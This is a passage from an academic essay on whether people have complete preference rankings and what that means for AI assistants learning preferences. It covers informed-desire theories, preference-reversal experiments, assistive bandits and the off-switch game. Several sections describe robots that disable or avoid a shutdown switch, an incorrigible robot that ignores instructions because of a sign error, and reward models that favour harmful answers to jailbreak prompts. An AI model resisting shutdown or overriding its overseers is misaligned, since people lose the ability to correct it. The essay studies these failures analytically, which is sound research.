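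In the best-known modern version, Peter Railton's, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they looked at their actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self becomes an adviser to the actual self. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) uses wine to explain why. Someone who has tried every wine has a refined palate and wants expensive bottles. Their less experienced self wouldn't enjoy those bottles enough to justify the price, so the informed self shouldn't recommend them.

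But the adviser needs some standard for adjusting his own desires to suit his other self. Shemmer points out that the definition is circular if the standard is what would be good for that self. He also imagines an informed self who converts to a religion when his information permits conversion but doesn't require it. Another version of the same person, with the same information, could reasonably have not converted. The two would then give different advice, and we couldn't tell from the information which to follow.

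### Can one viewer judge both lives?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable. One of his examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives are possible. Suppose Harriet is comparing a life like that with a city journalist's. If she watches the journalist's film first, she can't then experience the Amish life as someone who has never known anything else. If she watches the Amish film first, she sees the city as a newcomer from a closed community.

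Sobel considers a way around this, in which the viewer forgets each life before experiencing the next and gets all her memories back at the end. But she might judge the lives differently at each stage. Suppose she rates the Amish life 9 and the journalist's 2 during the Amish film, but rates them 3 and 8 during the journalist's film. Restoring both sets of memories doesn't determine which ratings to trust. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* suggests counting only how someone feels about a life while she is leading it. That would favor the Amish life, by 9 to 8, but the scores come from two different selves, as Aneri's did. The rule also gives up the idea that Harriet's preference between the lives decides which is better.

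Rosati (1995) argues that no suitable judge may exist. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity to them. Unlike a choice between licorice and peach ice cream, this choice changes the person's tastes, because she will develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. To appreciate both lives from the inside, a judge would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Even if such a judge existed, the person choosing might not care what the judge wanted, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would.

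Some of the replies are good. Norlin says Rosati shows that the adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible, and that a theory could require only as much information as the person can take in. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts a person's ideals among the things that move her, so if Harriet lacks empathy but wishes she had more, she has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser. Gwern's *Against Utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, describes a reply by Anton Tupa, who thinks a judge can know what a life is like without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Gwern himself rejects the demand that the judge never make a mistake, because no way of judging anything could meet it.

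Harriet could avoid the worst of these problems by watching only as much of each film as she can take in while remaining recognizably herself. According to Murphy (1999), though, Sobel thinks that people's limits, which a full-information account removes, help shape their capacity to value things. If so, a designer can't treat Harriet's limits merely as obstacles to seeing what she prefers. Somebody also has to decide where each film stops, and Harriet's verdict may depend on that choice.

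The ranking may also depend on how the films are made. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a person should repeatedly and vividly picture all the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, and see which desires survive. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that people can picture the same facts in different ways, and that these differences affect what they want. A film of the emigrant's life abroad could open with a censored newspaper or with a free hospital. Both versions could be accurate and contain the same facts.

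An obvious answer is to show her every version in every order. If her verdict never changes, the choice of version doesn't matter. If it does change, the two lives may be incomparable for her. A commenter on Gwern's summary sensibly suggests this for cases where some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend the other. This keeps the idea of an informed judge but gives up the complete ordering.

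A comment on Gwern's summary quotes an argument by David Enoch on this question. People make sure that a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if Harriet's verdict reflects a preference she already has, the film should be as complete as possible to remove sources of error. If her verdict creates the preference, a more complete film may help her choose wisely, but it can't make her answer more accurate.

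### Preference reversals

Psychologists have tested whether people give the same answer when asked about the same preference in different ways. The most famous experiments, by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, used pairs of bets like this one.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

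In the first experiment in their 1971 paper, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

These answers don't fit any transitive ranking in which more money is better. Suppose Harriet chooses the safe bet but would sell it for $3.50, and wants at least $5 for the long shot. Then she prefers the long shot to $4.50, $4.50 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot.

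The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students weren't trying hard, since the bets were imaginary. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They asked 44 students to make the decisions for a flat fee and another 46 to make them with real money at stake. When students chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. When they chose the long shot, they made the opposite reversal only 11% of the time in the first group and 13% in the second. Carelessness would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern.

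The usual explanation is that naming a price makes people focus on the prizes, so they give the $16 more weight than they do when choosing. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) added comparisons with fixed sums of money to find out which answers caused the reversals. Only about 10% of the reversals reflected circular choices, while about two thirds came from overpricing the long shot.

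A defender of the convention can therefore say that people do have a ranking, that their choices reveal it, and that they are bad at naming prices. This may be right, but the defender needs a reason to trust the choices over the prices, because Russell ties preferences to the choices a person would make, and selling a bet at one price but not at another is also a choice.

The effect isn't confined to gambling. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road safety programs. One would reduce annual deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people were given the programs with one cost missing and asked to fill in the figure that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would pick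 that program. The emigrant might likewise tell an assistant that she prefers the free country, but when it asks what salary would make the two countries equally attractive, her answer might imply that she prefers the other one.

### Which answers stay the same

Preferences can be constructed without being arbitrary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people construct them from reasons and values. If Harriet's reasons lead her to the same answer however an assistant asks, it matters little that she didn't have the answer stored beforehand. The critics' case depends on people's answers changing with how they reach them.

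Some answers become more stable with experience. Chu and Chu (1990) let traders exploit people who reversed their preferences between bets, and found that a few losing trades removed most of the reversals. The result doesn't show whether these people discovered what they really preferred or adopted a consistent policy to avoid losing money, since either would have reduced the reversals.

The evidence is more favorable to Russell for some of the choices that matter most. Low and colleagues (2005) reviewed long-term studies of vocational interests, such as whether someone prefers working with people or with machines. These interests became much more stable during the college years and stayed that way for the next two decades. Auriemma and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed studies that asked people more than once what treatment they would want near death.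 In 17 of the 24 studies with enough data, over 70% of people's preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among healthier older people, and they were also more stable among people who had already planned their care.

But stability after the first answer doesn't show that a preference existed before it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Many didn't notice, and they became more likely to choose the face they had first rejected when they compared the same pair again. Believing they had chosen a face seems to have been enough to create a preference for it.

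### From small bets to whole lives

The reversal experiments show that people can lack a single ranking even of simple options, so a defender of the definition can't assume one exists in harder cases. But the experiments don't show that people lack a ranking of most options. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the bets so that their average values were almost equal, which makes reversals easier to produce. Hardly anyone would reverse a preference between a good chance of $4 and a good chance of $400. People probably also have firm preferences between many pairs of lives, including any pair in which only one is a catastrophe.

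Close comparisons between lives may be more or less stable than close comparisons between bets. They might be more stable because people think about careers for months but choose between bets in seconds. But two bets differ only in their chances and prizes, while two lives differ in many ways that have no common unit, so a question about lives can direct attention to many more things. Higher stakes alone may not help, since Grether and Plott found more reversals when they used real money, although their stakes were still small.

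### Helping someone who is still learning what she likes

Assistance games usually assume that the person knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard problem about learning by trial and error. Each "arm" pays out at random around its own average, and the player has to find a good one without spending too many turns on the others.

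In the assistive version, each round goes like this.

1. Harriet asks for one of the arms, based on what she has experienced so far.
2. Robbie sees her request and decides which arm to pull, which may be a different one.
3. Harriet experiences the reward. Robbie never sees it and has to infer it from her later requests.

Suppose the arms are breakfasts. She knows that toast pleases her 60% of the time. Durian would please her 80% of the time, but she dislikes the first one she tries, so she goes back to toast and never asks for durian again. If Robbie assumes that she already knows what she likes, he will serve whatever she asks for most often, and she will eat toast forever. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that makes this assumption can leave a learner with the worse option permanently. A robot that treats her as still learning can serve durian again from time to time and see whether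 her requests change.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with different ways of learning and measured how much assistance changed their total reward. Each simulation had four arms and 50 rounds, and each round gave a reward of either 1 or 0.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot assumes she knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
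| Same again after a 1, switch after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The second person gains the most, although her strategy is a poor one when she is alone, because she keeps leaving good options after a single bad result. With Robbie's help it works very well, because each request tells him whether she liked what he last served. He can then do the learning for her. Over 50 rounds, the pair fell only 3.5 short of what they would have earned by always choosing the best arm, and the best unassisted strategy fell 3.2 short. (In the last row, the small loss with the correct model arose because the method for training the robot was only approximate.)

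In this model, Harriet starts out ignorant of a ranking that already exists. The model draws each arm's average reward at random before the first round, and nothing she or Robbie does can change it, so the arms have a complete and transitive ordering from the start. She also gets up to 50 tries, whereas a person can't try out a career and a family 50 times. Chan and colleagues list other limits. Their people are simulated, and their world has no changing state that could affect how good an option is.

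Suppose instead that Harriet has no settled taste in music and will come to love whichever of jazz or folk she hears first. If Robbie starts with jazz, she will soon ask for jazz every day, and he will conclude that she liked it better all along. If he had started with folk, he would have concluded the same about folk. He can't tell from her requests whether he has discovered her taste or created it.

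*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) adds risk-averse people and lets the robot see the rewards. The robot treats their aversion as a bias and corrects for it. This correction is reasonable if the person's real aim is the highest average reward, but it would override the teacher with the injured leg if her caution is part of what she wants.

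### What would settle the question

Robbie could find out more if he were helping many people like Harriet and chose at random which music each heard first. If their final favorites depended on the order, he would know that he was influencing them. Researchers could run the same test on important choices that people actually face, such as whether to emigrate, by writing detailed descriptions of life after leaving and life after staying, and choosing at random which one each person reads first.

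Researchers would have to vary the order of the descriptions and the form of the question. Some people could choose between two lives, others could say which one they would reject, and others could name the salary that would make the two equally good. Everyone would answer again weeks later. The researchers could also add a small improvement to one option, to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

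Suppose 1,000 people take part, and half of them read about staying first. If 70% of that group choose to stay, but only 30% of the other group do, then the verdicts of at least 40% of people depend on the order. If 50% of each group choose to stay, the order may have had no effect, or it may have pushed some people one way and an equal number the other. To rule out the second possibility, researchers would have to compare each person's answers in both orders, as well as comparing the groups. They would need to wait long enough between tests for people to forget their first answer, since people might otherwise just repeat it.

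If people gave consistent answers across different orders, formats and repeated tests, that would be strong evidence that they have a ranking of the lives described. Systematic inconsistencies would support the critics. The result would probably differ from pair to pair. Random changes of mind would be harder to interpret, because a person with a weak preference and a person with none could both waver. Answers that changed over several years might reflect a change in preferences, so the repeated tests can't be too far apart.

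No experiment could show whether a perfectly stable answer was stored in someone's mind or worked out each time they were asked. An assistant wouldn't need to know, because it could predict the answer either way.

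## What happens when an assistant assumes a ranking its user lacks

Assuming that Harriet has a ranking can do harm only where her answers vary because she has no settled view. Even there, the assumption may be close enough to the truth to be harmless. One way to find out is to check whether a machine that is unsure what a person wants should still let her switch it off when she has no ranking.

### Why an uncertain machine asks

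*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes in general terms the choice Robbie faced over the hotel booking. Suppose Harriet travels to the same city for work every week, and Robbie is considering an expensive hotel instead of her usual cheap one. He thinks there is a 60% chance that the change is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20.

- Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
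- Switching himself off is worth 0.
- If he asks, she accepts when the hotel is worth 10 and switches him off otherwise, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If U is the value of the action to her, asking gives her U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. That is never less than U or 0, so on average asking is at least as good as either alternative. Its advantage over the better alternative is the smaller of the gains she keeps by accepting good plans (here 6) and the losses she avoids by refusing bad ones (here 8).

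The advantage shrinks as Robbie becomes more confident. If he were 99% sure that the hotel was good for her, asking would spare her an expected loss of only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and he would stop asking if the time and attention each question took were worth more than that to her. A robot with no doubt will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. Sometimes we want a robot not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

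The calculation relies on several assumptions:

1. The hotel has one definite value to Harriet.
2. She knows that value, and her answer always reflects it.
3. Robbie wants what is best for her, and his beliefs about the possible values are reasonable.
4. She knows everything relevant that he knows.
5. Asking is free, he asks only once, and he has no other way to learn the value.

Researchers have examined what happens without some of these assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if Robbie could learn the value in another way, he might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for himself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that both players see everything, and finds that a robot may then avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational and both have the same payoff. For example, Robbie might know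 that her usual hotel has bedbugs but have no way to tell her, and so expect her to refuse a change that would be good for her. These results all keep the assumption that the hotel has one definite value.

### A user with two standards

The following hypothetical example changes that assumption. Harriet judges the hotel by two standards. For comfort, she rates it 10, because she sleeps and works better there. For saving toward her daughter's education, she rates it −20. She has no view on how to weigh the two against each other, so she has no overall verdict. When Robbie asks, she has to answer, and half the time she says yes.

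Robbie assumes that the hotel has one value, either 10 or −20, and that each of her answers has a 10% chance of being a mistake. Before each trip he does whatever looks best for that trip alone.

| Harriet's answers so far | Robbie's belief that the hotel is worth 10 | Value of booking without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | −2 | 4.6 |
| Yes | 93% | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Yes, yes | 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 |
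| No | 14% | −15.7 | −0.4 |

After two yeses he books the hotel every week without asking. After a single no at the start, he never mentions it again, because dropping the idea is worth 0 and asking is worth slightly less. A yes followed by a no puts him back at 60%, and he asks again. He has a one in three chance of ending up booking without asking and a two in three chance of dropping the idea for good. He reaches one of these outcomes after two answers on average.

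The same method works well for a user who does have a verdict. If the hotel really were worth −20 to her and she made mistakes 10% of the time, Robbie would end up booking it without asking in only about 1% of cases, so his 99% confidence would be justified. It isn't justified for Harriet, because her answers show only what was on her mind at the time.

On any one trip, Harriet isn't worse off with either hotel, because she has no preference between them. But suppose that a year later she decides that her daughter's education comes first. Every booking now costs her 20, and Robbie has stopped asking the question that would reveal the change. He may also have concluded that she values comfort over saving in general, and upgraded her flights.

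Giving Robbie a more accurate model doesn't automatically fix this. Suppose he scores booking 10 for comfort and −20 for saving, and the usual hotel 0 for both. If she will say yes half the time whatever he does, asking scores 5 and −10. None of the three choices beats another on both standards, so the original argument for asking no longer applies. He needs a further rule, such as leaving the decision to her whenever her standards disagree.

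A better argument for asking applies if the question leads her to settle on one standard. If she settles on comfort, she says yes and gets 10. If she settles on saving, she says no and gets 0 instead of −20. Either way, asking gives her the best result by the standard she has adopted. So it can still be true that Robbie should ask when she has a preferential gap, but for a different reason.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look imperfectly rational to the robot, because she may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. A robot has less reason to defer to someone it considers unreliable. They trace the problem to a common way of training chatbots, in which raters must pick one of two answers and can't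 say that they can't compare them.

### Other wrong models of the person

Leaving out preferential gaps is one of many ways a model of a person can be wrong. Designers could try to include every known human bias, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that designers might still miss an important one. This makes it useful to know how much damage an omission does.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can make a person's instructions useless. In its example game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmer has reversed a sign, so that the robot calculates 2 + 52θ for the risky action. The robot then takes that action whatever the person tells it, because the action looks better under every value of θ it considers. In half of these cases,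 or 5% of all games, θ is 1 and the person loses 50. These losses lower her average result by 2.5, while the other 95% of games can raise it by at most 1.9, so she expects to lose however she plays.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. If the programmer hard-codes the robot to obey, she can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch, the average becomes negative again. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, which means dropping the continuity axiom.

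The robot in Carey's game can't learn that its formula is wrong, because all its hypotheses share that formula. Similarly, Robbie can't learn that Harriet has no verdict, because she has one in all his hypotheses. His mistake is less extreme, though, because her answers still change what he does.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines less drastic errors. It simulates a person who sometimes gives bad orders and a robot that infers her preferences from her orders and may disobey. Each of the 10 actions had 10 features, and her preferences were weights on those features. With the right list of features, the robot did better than one that always obeyed. Giving it too many features was much safer than giving it too few. With features missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. With irrelevant features added,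 it obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen to follow each one had it seen only that order. If it would often have disobeyed, its list of features is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. When features were missing, a robot with this check did better than one without it.

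Harriet would probably pass the check, because no single order looks strange. Ordering the expensive hotel makes sense if comfort has a large weight, and refusing it makes sense if saving does. A related safeguard has the same limitation. Lazarski and Fisac note that a robot would typically lose confidence and do nothing if it saw an action very unlikely under every goal it was considering. But one of Robbie's two hypotheses predicts a yes and the other a no, so neither answer would alert him.

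A robot can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

In a simulation, a person showed a robot how to cross a grid with lava on it, but the robot had a mistaken list of the routes she could take. Each kind of mistake was tested in 24 cases, and the median reward the robot lost because of it was zero for every kind. The average loss was 0.228 when the robot's list contained all her routes plus a better one she didn't have. It rose to 2.059 when the list also left out some of the routes she did have. A few large losses, of up to 24.7, accounted for most of that average.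 In the worst cases, she had chosen the best of several bad routes, but it was the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that she wanted to spend as long as possible in the lava.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel out. If the person would make the same choice from either list, and the robot is as likely to mistake list A for list B as the reverse, the expected loss is zero. The same kind of assumption can therefore be harmless in most cases and disastrous in a few. Like Milli and colleagues, they recommend a richer model, one that errs toward assuming too many options. The equivalent for Robbie would be to add the hypothesis that Harriet has no verdict. Neither group tested this.

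### One score for several standards

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers is better and fit a single score to their choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what this score measures when the choices depend on information the model isn't given, which they call hidden context. This could be who is answering or which of her standards Harriet has in mind.

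The usual fitting method, based on the Bradley–Terry model, provably ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its average chance of being chosen over each of the other options. This can produce a ranking that nobody has. Suppose the emigrant, torn between freedom at home and security abroad, thinks about freedom in half of her comparisons and security in the other half. A developer asks her to compare staying, leaving, and staying but paying a $1,000 fine.

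| Option | Against staying | Against leaving | Against staying with a fine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | – | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Leave | 50% | – | 50% | 50% |
| Stay with a fine | 0% | 50% | – | 25% |

The fitted score ranks staying above leaving, although she chose each half the time when she compared them directly. Staying scores higher only because the developer included a worse version of it. If the extra option had been leaving with a fine, leaving would have scored higher. A chatbot trained on this score would push her toward one country because of the questions the developer chose.

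The method also doesn't measure how much an answer matters to each user. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of −1 to each of the wealthy 80%, because it wastes their time, and 20 to each of the others. Its average value is 3.2, but an answer that includes it loses 80% of its comparisons with one that doesn't, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information to recover the average value, so no method of learning from them can always avoid this problem.

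A single score does no harm if the hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every option, because the fitted score then ranks the options in the same order as their average values. The emigrant's two standards don't meet this condition, because switching from one to the other raises the value of leaving and lowers the value of staying.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on a public set of chatbot comparisons. In half of them, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. They trained one scoring model on each half and a third on both halves, without labels showing which standard raters had used. They then gave the models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the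 one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%.

They propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range shows how much of the variation in scores comes from hidden context. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. A developer could therefore tell that some context was missing without knowing what it was. Another version, which scored each answer by the bottom of its range, ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, and recognized helpful answers just as well.

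Unlike ordinary uncertainty about a score, the range doesn't shrink to a point as more data comes in. This makes it a promising way to detect preferential gaps, but a wide range alone isn't enough to identify one. Two raters with complete and opposite rankings would produce the same wide range as one person who can't decide. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to record who gave each answer and ask the same person more than once.

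### Uncertainty as a substitute for a gap

The best defense of the convention is that Robbie can imitate a preferential gap by staying uncertain about which complete ranking Harriet has. This works before her first answer, because he gives each hypothesis a reasonable probability and asks, as he should if he knew about her two standards. It becomes a problem when he treats her answers as evidence, because her gap remains even after they have removed his uncertainty.

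A defender can fix this by having Robbie assume that Harriet's ranking changes at random from week to week. He then can't use last week's answer to predict this week's, so asking is always worth 6 and he never stops asking. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' learning methods already allow a person to have different preferences in every round. For weekly hotel bookings, this may be all an assistant needs.

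The imitation fails when he can't ask. If Harriet is on a plane, he has to choose without her. A discount on the expensive hotel worth 3 by either standard raises his average from −2 to 1, so he books it, even though Harriet would be as torn as before, like the emigrant offered $1,000. An assistant with a partial ordering could instead follow a rule she had approved in advance, such as keeping to her usual hotel when in doubt.

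Permanent uncertainty can also make an assistant less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Exaggerating its uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. If Robbie assumed that all of Harriet's preferences changed every week, he would keep asking whether she still dislikes smoking rooms. He should assume this only where she has a gap in her preferences, so he has to find out where those gaps are. An assistant that uses partial orderings will also ask too many questions if it sees gaps where there are none.

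Machines can learn partial orderings, at least in simulations. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utility functions who kept both options when each scored higher on one of the functions. For example, she chose an option scoring 9.47 and 3.05 over one scoring 7.25 and 1.79, but kept both when the alternative scored 9.1 and 8.88. From 100 such choices, their method recovered both functions well enough to reproduce her choices. This was an easy test because the simulated person followed the rule that the method assumed. The method also needs data from people who were free to keep both options, and most training data for chatbots isn't collected that way.

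### Comparing the assistants on real users

Researchers could test whether assuming a ranking does harm in practice by having, say, 200 people use three assistants for a month each, in random order, to plan trips, meals and spending. The first assistant would fit a complete ranking to each user's answers and track its uncertainty. The second would fit a partial ordering and could conclude that neither option is better. The third would test the defender's repair by assuming that a user's ranking changes at random wherever her answers have varied.

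The assistants should look identical and have the same limit on questions. They should all let users say they can't compare two options. Otherwise, the assistant that uses a partial ordering might do better only because it had more information. Before the trial, researchers would ask each user about some of the choices in different orders and formats to find out which of her answers are stable.

They could then count how often each assistant acts without asking, how often users undo its actions, and how many questions users have to answer. People with a preferential gap may also undo their own decisions, so the researchers would need to compare how often users undo the assistant's decisions with how often they undo their own. They should report the results for stable and unstable choices separately, because gaps may be rare. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people reported gaps in only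 about 3% of comparisons between simple gambles. If that held here, an assistant that mishandled every gap would get only about 3 more decisions wrong in every 100 than one that mishandled none, and an overall average could easily hide the difference.

If users were equally happy with the first two assistants even where their answers were unstable, the assumption of a complete ranking would be false but harmless for everyday choices. If only the third matched the partial ordering, designers could keep complete rankings as long as they stopped treating every answer as lasting evidence. If the partial ordering did better than all three, the assumption itself would be harmful. Researchers couldn't run such a trial on decisions like emigration, which most people make at most once, so they would have to use results from hotels and meals to judge how an assistant would handle the choices where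 a mistake does the most harm.
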